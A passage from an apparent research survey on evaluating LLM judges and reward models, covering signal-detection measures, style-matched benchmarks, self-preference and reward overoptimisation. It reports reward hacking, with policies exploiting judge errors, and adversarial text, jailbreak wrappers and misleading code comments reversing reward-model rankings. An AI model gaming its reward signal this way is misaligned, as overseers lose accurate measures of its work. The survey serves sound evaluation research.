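| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 63.4% | 91% | 45% | 1.49 | −0.6 |
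| DeepSeek-V3.1 | yes | 76.2% | 75% | 23% | 1.40 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | no | 74.0% | 89% | 30% | 1.73 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 74.0% | 83% | 29% | 1.51 | −0.2 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | no | 79.4% | 75% | 19% | 1.54 | +0.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | yes | 52.8% | 85% | 57% | 0.87 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 58.2% | 84% | 50% | 1.02 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 33.2% | 96% | 86% | 0.65 | −1.4 |

Claude's accuracy rose by 8 points while its d′ fell. More than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy just by failing more of them. With equal spreads, the criterion that maximises accuracy is

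c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′,

where p is the share of right answers. With Claude's original d′, this gives 0.64, almost exactly where its criterion ended up. Had Claude kept that d′ and only become strict enough to pass 8% of the wrong answers, it would have passed 67% of the right ones and scored about 87%, which is better than the 84% it actually scored. With the observed pass rates and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, showing the reasoning would have *lowered* its accuracy from 81% to 74%.

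The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.1 predicts an accuracy of 77% from added strictness alone. Its actual accuracy was 76.2%, so added strictness could account for the whole 13-point gain without any improvement in discrimination.

Only 116 of the 500 answers were right, which makes the estimates of d′ imprecise. Treating the two conditions as independent samples gives a standard error of about 0.23 for Claude's fall of 0.29 and about 0.27 for Qwen3-8B's fall of 0.37, so neither fall is clearly different from zero. By contrast, the shift in Claude's criterion is nearly nine times its standard error, and GLM-4-Z1-32B's loss of discrimination is about three times its standard error.

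Claude's results also varied with the model that wrote the answers. Without seeing the reasoning, Claude passed 43% of Qwen3-8B's answers but only 14% of Qwen3-14B's and 12% of Qwen3-32B's, although the larger models were right more often. Showing Claude the reasoning lowered its d′ from 1.4 to 1.2 for Qwen3-32B's answers. It apparently raised d′ from 1.4 to 1.7 for Qwen3-14B's answers, though this comparison relies on correcting an evident misprint. The safest conclusion is that reasoning from the Qwen models made Claude stricter but had no consistent effect on its discrimination.

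### Reasoning that misleads strong judges

The results were very different when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning. About 46% of its answers to Natural Questions were right. When Claude saw the reasoning, it passed 63% of the wrong answers instead of 12%, and 78% of the right ones instead of 92%. A lower threshold can't explain this, since it would have raised both rates. Claude's d′ fell from 2.6 to 0.4. GPT-4o passed 87% of the wrong answers instead of 17%, and its d′ fell from 2.5 to 0.7.

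Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. They may be right, but a different generator also produces different answers and mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing quality. It does show that being a strong judge offers little protection against sufficiently persuasive reasoning. Because the set was close to balanced, the damage showed up here in accuracy, which fell from 90.0% to 55.8% for Claude.

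### Inserting irrelevant facts

To find out which features of the reasoning matter, Tu and colleagues inserted a fixed block of general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's reasoning on Natural Questions. The block covered the length of the Earth's orbit, the freezing point of water, the number of bones in the body, and the largest ocean and tallest mountain. Everything in the original block was true but irrelevant to the question, which was meant to disrupt the fluency of the reasoning. In other versions, they made some of the statements false. These are the overall pass rates, on a set where 44.8% of the answers were right:

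| Judge | No reasoning | Original reasoning | True facts at the start | Mostly false facts at the start | True facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Tu and colleagues infer that judges respond to both fluency and factual accuracy, and that even weak judges can notice flaws if they are obvious enough. But they don't report pass rates separately for right and wrong answers, so nobody can calculate d′ or c from this table. Some of the pass rates are still low enough to show that a judge failed most of the right answers. After true facts were inserted, DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 1.0% of the answers, so it must have failed at least 98% of the right ones. GPT-4o must have failed at least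 59% of them. These judges became so strict that they were nearly useless for recognising correct work, although the inserted facts were irrelevant to the answers and an odd opening may justify only some suspicion.

The effect of false statements is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 18.4% with no false statements to 13.4% with one and 8.6% with two, then rose to 23.4% in the version labelled as entirely false. As printed, that version still correctly names the Pacific as the largest ocean, while the version labelled as having three errors calls it the smallest. Reordering the versions by their actual number of false claims doesn't produce a steady trend either.

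Besides changing fluency, inserting the block about bones and oceans made the reasoning longer and less relevant, and the judge may have taken the block as part of the answer to a different question. A control with an equally long but relevant block would help separate these explanations.

### When most answers are right

On GSM8K, 94.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, so a judge could reach that accuracy by being lenient enough to pass every answer. When Qwen3-8B also acted as the judge, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%. Only 30 answers were wrong, but the judge passed 26 of them (87%) after seeing the reasoning, up from 12 (40%).

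The gap between the judge's two pass rates shrank from 36 points to 13, but d′ rose from 0.97 to 1.75. The two measures disagree because the z-transform magnifies differences near 100%, and the judge now passed 469 of the 470 right answers instead of 358. If it had failed just two more right answers, d′ would have been 1.38. With so few wrong answers and a true positive rate so close to 100%, we can't tell from these data whether discrimination improved.

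MATH500 offers a cleaner comparison because Tu and colleagues also tested a balanced subset of 70 right and 70 wrong answers, changing only the mix of answers. On the full set, where 84.8% of the answers were right, showing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 85.0% to 86.6%. On the balanced subset, showing the reasoning lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

The share of misleading items can distort accuracy in the same way. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare two answers about an image and tend to prefer the more informative one, even if it contradicts the image. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, but fell to slightly above chance when the experimenters raised that share to 50%.

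### Choosing a summary measure

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the gap itself, known as Youden's J:

J = TPR − FPR.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and 1 − FPR, equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. Neither measure depends on the share of right answers in the test set. In one of their examples, 8.3% of the test items are policy violations. A judge that catches 57% of the violations has higher ordinary accuracy than one that catches 76% (90% against 85%), but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81).

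When a judge compares two systems, the measured difference in their success rates is J times the true difference. When Claude saw the reasoning on Natural Questions, its J fell from 0.62 to 0.48, so a true difference of 10 points would have appeared as 4.8 points instead of 6.2, even though Claude's accuracy was higher. This assumes that both systems' wrong answers are equally convincing. If only one system embellishes, the judge has a different false positive rate for each, and the more persuasive system can score higher without being better.

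But J still depends on the threshold, as the crossed experiment showed, so it describes a judge only at its current setting. If J is low but d′ is high, a different threshold could make the judge more useful.

The best threshold also depends on what the scores are for. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses systems that generate N answers and submit a random one from those that the judge accepts. If every answer has the same chance p of being right, the success rate is

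[p × TPR / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N],

where s is the chance that the judge accepts an answer. With Claude's pass rates and p = 23.2%, the lenient setting without reasoning succeeds 21% of the time from one answer, and the strict setting with reasoning only 13%. From six answers onwards the strict setting does better, and with unlimited answers the rates approach 49% and 69%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the exact crossover would differ, but a stricter judge can be an improvement even if it discriminates no better.

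### When the spreads are unequal

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally among right and wrong answers. If it doesn't, d′ changes as the threshold moves, and a mere change of threshold can look like a loss of discrimination. Plotting z(TPR) against z(FPR) reveals the problem. The points for one judge at different thresholds form a straight line whose slope, s, is the spread for wrong answers divided by the spread for right ones. The usual correction is

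d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(TPR) − s × z(FPR)],

which equals d′ when s is 1.

*Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of thousands of memory experiments in which two conditions had the same sensitivity but different thresholds. Percent correct, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, d′ and a common estimate of the area under the ROC curve all showed a difference in sensitivity too often. Only d_a kept the rate of these errors near the intended 5% in almost all circumstances.

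Unequal spreads are likely in language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and ranged from 0.52 to 0.65 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one dataset.

A slope in that range would change the interpretation of the Natural Questions results. For Qwen3-8B, the weak judge, the two pairs of pass rates, with and without reasoning, lie on a line with a slope of 0.65. If that is its true slope, it lost no discrimination and only became more lenient. Claude, the strong judge, would need a slope of 1.33 to have lost no discrimination. With a slope of 0.65, its sensitivity would have fallen from 2.0 to 1.3, a larger loss than d′ suggests. Cacioli measured models' confidence in their own answers rather than their verdicts on other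 models' work, so the slopes may not transfer to judges, but there is no reason to assume a slope of 1 either.

Estimating the slope takes several points on the ROC curve, and a single pass/fail verdict per answer provides only one. To get more, an experimenter can ask the judge for a confidence rating, or read the probability it assigns to "pass", and apply a series of thresholds to those scores. AUROC calculated from the verdicts alone still depends on the judge's threshold. The definition in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) counts a tie as half a win, so for a judge with only two possible scores it reduces to balanced accuracy.

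For judges that give marks on a scale, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each rater's severity separately from the quality of the work. It applies this method to five-point ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 17 language models and human raters. The same method could show whether embellishment makes a judge more lenient towards all responses or changes which ones it prefers, if the experiment includes plain and embellished versions of both good and bad responses.

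## How do matched-response benchmarks separate style from correctness?

Most preference-trained reward models have no set score threshold for a correct response, so researchers usually test them on ranking accuracy, or how often they score the better of two responses higher. This measures how well a model judges correctness only if the two responses differ in no other way.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that earlier benchmarks often saved money by taking the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. Strong models also tend to write longer and tidier answers. If the better response is longer in 80% of the pairs, a reward model that only counts words will score 80% without assessing correctness.

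To keep a judge from scoring well on style alone, the experimenter writes every response in several styles and compares each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one. A judge that always picks the longer response is then right only when the correct response is longer, so its accuracy averages about 50%.

### A three-by-three grid

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and Liu and colleagues kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. GPT-4o's answers were long and used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a plain version, and summarised the plain version to make a concise one.

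| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Correct, detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Correct, detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

In the hard cells, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In the easy cells, the correct response has it. A simple model of the results assumes that being correct adds q to a response's lead and the more elaborate style adds b, both measured relative to the noise in the scores. Then

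easy = Φ(q + b), normal = Φ(q), hard = Φ(q − b),

so b is half of z(easy) − z(hard), and q is half of their sum. The last column below applies this to four of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | b ÷ q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% | 1.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 0.7 |
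| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% | 1.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% | −0.5 |

Skywork had the best average, but elaborate style affected its rankings slightly more than correctness did. Its hard accuracy was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. BTRM and SOLAR had almost the same average but opposite style biases, with SOLAR slightly preferring the plainer response. The ratios are rough because they pool four very different domains, but the same two numbers predict each model's normal accuracy to within about 4 points.

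In the grid's chat data, the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so even the "normal" cells slightly penalise a model that scores longer responses higher. GPT-4o has also rewritten the plain-text version once and the summary twice, but the Markdown version not at all, which is the kind of imbalance that double rewriting is meant to avoid.

A 40-token summary contains less information than a 400-token answer. A reader might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one error to a correct summary, so part of b may reflect the value of the extra content. Comparing plain and Markdown versions of detailed answers isolates style better, because removing the formatting should leave the content unchanged. Averaging that comparison with the other two hard cells hides this difference.

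### When rankings and scores disagree

One example in RM-Bench is an explanation of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to the correct version, 4.47 to a version with one crucial word wrong, and 4.66 to a longer wrong version. A ranking test counts the comparison between the first two as a success, although the margin is only 0.01.

Let m be the correct response's lead over the wrong one. If an edit changes their scores by δ_correct and δ_wrong, the ranking reverses when

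δ_wrong − δ_correct > m.

Adding 3 points to both scores never reverses a ranking, but adding 0.02 to only the lower score can if the two are close. A large shared shift still matters if someone compares scores with a fixed threshold, for example to filter training data. A tiny shift that reverses many close pairs would barely change the average score.

For the code items in reWordBench, Wu and colleagues added comments, which don't affect what a program does. When they put the same disparaging comment on every line of both the correct and the wrong program, Skywork's 8B reward model still ranked 93% of pairs correctly. When they instead put approving comments on the wrong program, its accuracy fell to 22%.

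The benchmark's 28 transformations comprise 9 fixed templates, 10 kinds of natural noise such as typos and paraphrases, and 9 edits aimed at code, maths or safety. Not all of them preserve the meaning exactly, but all are meant to preserve the correct ranking. These are some of the largest drops, along with an ordinary paraphrase for comparison:

| Transformation | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
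|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak text around a harmful request | Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 91% | 8% |
| Misleading comments in code | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
| The other program's code added where it never runs | URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 13% |
| Prompt written in a letter-shifting cipher | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | Skywork-Reward-8B | 91% | 75% |

If an edit only confused the model, accuracy would fall towards 50%. Accuracy well below 50% means the edit systematically pushes the model towards the wrong response, as in the hard cells of RM-Bench. The cipher result is harder to interpret because a model that can't decode a harmful request has no basis for preferring a refusal over an answer, so failure to read the prompt may explain much of the drop.

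### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response y with human rating s and paraphrase y′, training minimises the average of

[S(y) − s]² + α[S(y) − S(y′)]²,

with α = 10 in the main experiments. The first term fits the human ratings, and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. On RewardBench's Chat Hard subset, the average loss of accuracy under the transformations fell from 16.6 points to 8.7.

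| Subset | Training | Original accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 points |
| Chat Hard | paraphrase | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 points |
| Safety | standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 points |
| Safety | paraphrase | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 points |

On Chat Hard, the accuracy gap between original and transformed items narrowed, but more than half of the change came from lower accuracy on the originals. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points on the originals and rose by 3.6 on the transformed items. The gap also narrowed on the safety items, but the model became less accurate on both versions. A smaller gap is therefore not enough to show that a reward model has improved.

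Oddly, the training barely reduced the loss under paraphrasing itself on Chat Hard, from 6.6 points to 6.4, but cut the loss under the other transformations from 17.1 to 8.9. Wu and colleagues emphasise the second result because the model had never trained on those transformations. The penalty seems to have done more than teach the model to recognise paraphrases, perhaps by making its scores less responsive to surface features in general.

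### Accuracy by condition

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, replace a judge's single accuracy figure with eight figures. They collected 2,092 questions with known answers, on subjects from medicine and law to school maths. GPT-4o wrote a wrong answer to each by planting one error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overclaim that drops a hedge, or an omitted essential condition. Four of the eight figures give accuracy on these error types, three measure robustness to changes of style, length and order, and the last is a rating of the judge's explanations.

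For the robustness figures, a judge has to pick the correct answer in both versions of a pair:

| Judge | Both answers polished | Wrong answer padded | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% | 61.0% |

The first two columns test different things, so Llama's apparent resistance to formal style can't be compared directly with its apparent sensitivity to length. The style test makes both answers more formal, like the normal cells of RM-Bench, while the length test doubles the length of only the wrong answer, like a hard cell. Comparing the two biases would require a test that makes only the wrong answer more formal.

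Requiring a judge to be right in both response orders also matters, because a test of consistency alone would have made GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look much more alike. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 80.9% of pairs, but for 19.9% of pairs that verdict was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such stable mistakes on only 1.6% of pairs.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests only consistency, to avoid depending on human labels. It checks whether a judge reverses its preference when the order of the answers changes and whether its preferences form a coherent ranking. Across 13 judges, the first measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with results on LLMBar, a benchmark with labelled answers, so consistent judges tend to be more accurate. However, a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass both checks.

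On the full set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 97% of the invented facts but only 86% of the omissions, while GPT-4o-mini was right on 67% of the invented facts and 95% of the omissions. Li, Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that overall accuracy doesn't predict sensitivity to omissions.

Another possible explanation is length. Inventing a fact tends to make the wrong answer longer, and omitting a condition tends to make it shorter. A judge that favors longer answers would do badly on invented facts and well on omissions, and padding also misled GPT-4o-mini more easily than any other judge. Comparing only pairs whose two answers are the same length, within each error type, would test this.

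The judges' accuracy also depends on which model wrote the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers to 200 questions, every judge's accuracy fell on every type of error, by up to 40 points for invented facts. An automatic check had rated the two sets of errors as about equally subtle. The ranking of judges stayed nearly the same except on omissions, so it is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

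### Matched pairs with one flaw

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark designed to hold style fixed and change only correctness. Of its 1,203 pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and correct answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to contain one flaw, such as an unsupported authority, a missing step or a missing caveat. The rewrites had to keep the original length and structure, and they average 1.01 times as many words as the originals. That figure excludes the remaining 419 pairs, which come from LLMBar.

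On the 967 test pairs, eight reward models scored the correct answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of cases. The lowest result in any category was 21.4%, for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on answers that had lost their caveats. Length is unlikely to explain that result. Failure to detect the missing caveats is also unlikely to explain it alone, because that should produce a result of about 50%. This model seems to give higher scores to unhedged writing. Removing an unnecessary caveat from a correct answer would be a good control, since any rise in score would then have nothing to do with correctness.

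An experiment on the models' internals suggests that the matching worked reasonably well. A reward model of this type computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features. Liu, Bo and colleagues estimated a "style direction" by comparing the features of the longest and shortest correct answers, then edited the weights so that the score ignored it. After this edit, accuracy on each model's weakest categories fell by 0.8 points on average. It rose by 16.7 points when the score instead ignored directions estimated from the models' failures. A general preference for long, elaborate answers therefore explains few of these failures. The 16.7-point gain is less surprising because the researchers estimated those directions from other pairs in the same categories.

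The four benchmarks control different things:

| Test | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | which response is correct | length and formatting of each response, independently |
| reWordBench | which response should rank higher | wording, noise and format, usually in both responses |
| Conditional Accuracy Profiles, style | the planted error | formality of both answers |
| Conditional Accuracy Profiles, length | the correct answer and the planted error | length of the wrong answer |
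| RewardHackBench | length, structure and register, as far as the rewriter succeeded | correctness, through one flaw |

RewardHackBench alone can't show that style misled a model, because it has no second style for comparison. RM-Bench can show this, but it provides little information about which kinds of error a model misses.

### Adjusting for style after the fact

Leaderboards compare the natural answers of many systems without matching their lengths. One solution is to keep only pairs of answers with similar lengths. Wu and colleagues did this for a language model's comparisons of two systems, keeping pairs whose lengths differed by at most 3 tokens. That left only 100 to 250 pairs per setting, from sets of about 3,000 prompts.

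Regression keeps all the data. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, extends the Bradley–Terry model with terms for style. In simplified form,

log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + β_length × ΔL + β_format × ΔF,

where θ is a system's strength and ΔL and ΔF are the differences in length and formatting. The adjusted leaderboard ranks systems by θ, which amounts to asking who would win if the two answers had the same style. RM-Bench took its two style features from this design.

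*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses regression to control for answer length on a leaderboard where a language model compares each system's answers with those of a baseline system. The regression includes terms for the system, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an adjusted win rate. The adjustment raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which shows closer agreement with human voters. But the Arena ranking wasn't adjusted for style at that time, so the increase isn't evidence that the judge became better at recognising correct answers.

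The main danger is that length can be a result of quality. Suppose system A beats system B in 73% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 1.0, and A's answers are 200 words longer. The regression estimates that every 100 extra words add 0.4 to the log-odds, so it attributes 0.8 of A's lead to length:

| How much of the length effect to remove | Remaining log-odds | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 73% |
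| Half, if half comes from useful content | 0.6 | 65% |
| All | 0.2 | 55% |

If A's answers are longer partly because they include necessary steps that B leaves out, the full adjustment removes credit that A earned. The votes alone can't determine which row is right, because a judge that rewards padding and a judge that rewards complete answers can produce the same coefficient. If A's answers are always longer than B's, β also has to be estimated from other systems or from an assumed form for the length effect.

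If an answer key exists, adding each answer's correctness to the regression would make the length coefficient describe preferences between equally correct answers, although one could still be more complete. In a crossed benchmark, style and correctness are uncorrelated by design, so simple averages are enough to separate their effects.

However, rewriting can't always replace adjustment. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that people who compared two answers from different models were already reacting to their style. The original votes may no longer apply if both answers are later rewritten in one style. Adjustment is then the only way to use those votes, while controlled pairs are better for finding out whether the judge itself is biased.

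### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference raises the same problem, with authorship in place of style. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are more often right. Counting how often it picks itself can't distinguish this from bias, but comparing answers with known correctness can:

| Judge's own answer | Other model's answer | What choosing its own answer means |
|---|---|---|
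| right | wrong | a correct verdict |
| wrong | right | a harmful mistake |
| right | right | a preference unrelated to the final answer's correctness |
| wrong | wrong | a preference unrelated to the final answer's correctness |

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and programming tasks to make this separation. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate, because their answers were better. On the questions they got wrong, though, stronger models showed more harmful self-preference. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced it.

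A judge may choose its own wrong answer without preferring its own writing. A model that has learned a false claim will repeat it when answering and accept it when judging. A control could replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that reaches the same wrong conclusion. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one in 60% of cases, and another model's version of the same mistake in 55%. Authorship then accounts for only 5 percentage points, and the rest comes from mistaken knowledge or weak reasoning.

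Li, Liu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had an advantage as a judge because it had written their benchmark's wrong answers, and found that it ranked only sixth of the seven judges. This ranking doesn't rule out self-preference. GPT-4o had also expanded many of the correct answers, so both answers in a pair often contained its writing. When only the wrong answer contained its writing, self-preference would have lowered its accuracy.

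The errors written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 allow a better test of self-preference. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had nearly the same accuracy on GPT-4o's invented facts, at 80% and 81%. If GPT-4o favoured its own writing, its accuracy should have fallen less than Llama's on Claude's errors. It fell by 38 points, and Llama's fell by 40. Claude Haiku 4.5, which might favour a related model, lost 31 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started at a similar level, lost 30. Neither comparison suggests self-preference, but each change is based on only 50 questions, so a moderate effect could have been missed.

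## Do tests on fixed text predict behaviour under training?

The experiments described so far test judges on text prepared in advance. In training, the model that learns from the judge's scores, called the *policy*, keeps producing new responses, so it can find ones that no tester thought to write.

### How training finds rare mistakes

Suppose a judge is almost perfect but always passes one odd type of wrong answer, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of a model's responses. A test on 1,000 ordinary responses has only about a 10% chance of including one. A best-of-N system that generates 60,000 responses to a question has a 99.8% chance of producing at least one.

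Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable, can reach the same answer in small steps. Developers often restrain it with a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model:

KL = average of ln[P_new(response) / P_old(response)] over the new policy's responses.

If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise between reward and penalty is a policy in which

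P_new(response) is proportional to P_old(response) × exp(S / λ).

With λ = 0.1 and a judge that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a pass multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000. What this does for the odd wrong answer depends on how often the policy can earn the reward honestly:

| Correct answers before training | Odd wrong answers before | Correct answers after | Odd wrong answers after |
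|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 69% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.05% |

In both rows, the judge's mistake is equally rare at the start of training. Answers that exploit it become dominant when the task is too hard for the policy, but they have little effect when the policy can often succeed. With a numerical reward model, wrong answers can become dominant on easy tasks too, because a strange wrong answer may score higher than any correct one.

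### Reward overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as a system optimises harder against an imperfect reward model. *Overoptimisation* is the point at which further optimisation makes responses worse. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

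"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold standard" in place of people, because human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models were trained on those labels. Responses were then optimised against a proxy and scored with the gold model.

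The gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, they found that

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling,

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-N gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. With reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

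Random error alone can't explain the fall. If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, it will rank 75% of random pairs correctly. A response that scores 4 points above the mean will on average be only 2 points better in quality, but expected quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the errors must differ at the top of the range, for example because some of the highest-scoring responses are systematically bad. A test on ordinary responses is weak evidence about that part of the range.

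Fixed-text tests were still of some use in this experiment. Gao and colleagues expected that two reward models with the same error on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this. But their reward models shared an architecture and a source of labels, so the result may not extend to judges built differently.

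Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also described how these algorithms' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, changed with KL divergence, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias is not enough to make a training signal safe.

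Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the improvement in true quality is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of quality among responses and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit holds however the developer fits the reward model. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), extra optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do harm. More data raises the limit very slowly. Doubling it takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, such as a trillion instead of a thousand.

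The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variance when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxy models of three sizes. It can help in deciding when to stop optimising. But the theory assumes that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so it doesn't describe a judge that reliably passes a particular kind of bad answer.

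### Fixed text and training in one study

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models for mathematics both on prepared text and as a source of training rewards. They set four criteria for a robust model:

- *Style invariance:* edits that preserve the meaning should leave the reward almost unchanged.
- *Logic sensitivity:* edits that corrupt the reasoning should lower it substantially.
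- *Adversarial resistance:* text optimised to raise the reward should not raise it on flawed solutions.
- *Optimisation alignment:* a policy trained on the reward should become more accurate.

The tests apply three levels of pressure. The first two criteria are tested with prepared edits, the third with an automatic search for text that raises the reward, and the fourth with reinforcement learning.

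The prepared edits came from GPT-4o, which altered solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the errors. Tiwari and colleagues scored both versions with two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. For Qwen, a solution's reward is its lowest step score, because the model learned to find the first error. For Skywork, which estimates the chance of eventual success, it is the score of the last step. These are the average changes in reward:

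| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Another question substituted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models pass the style test, and both react unevenly to corrupted logic. However, the paper is inconsistent about which model penalises a mismatched question. According to the main text, Skywork reliably does, with most reward changes near −0.8, while Qwen largely fails to. In the appendix table, Qwen's reward falls further than Skywork's. The table gives Skywork's changes a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of them can be −0.8 or lower, which contradicts the main text. Until someone resolves this,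 the experiment supports the claim that the two models have different weaknesses, but not the paper's description of those weaknesses.

Tiwari and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that current process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. Changing the numbers in the question but not the solution lowered Qwen's reward by 0.85, whereas a model that detected only fluency would have given nearly the same reward. Some rewards may also have fallen only slightly after the logic was corrupted because they were already low.

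The second level optimised added text on eight flawed solutions and tested it on eight others. The added text greatly raised the rewards from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter one and failed against Qwen.

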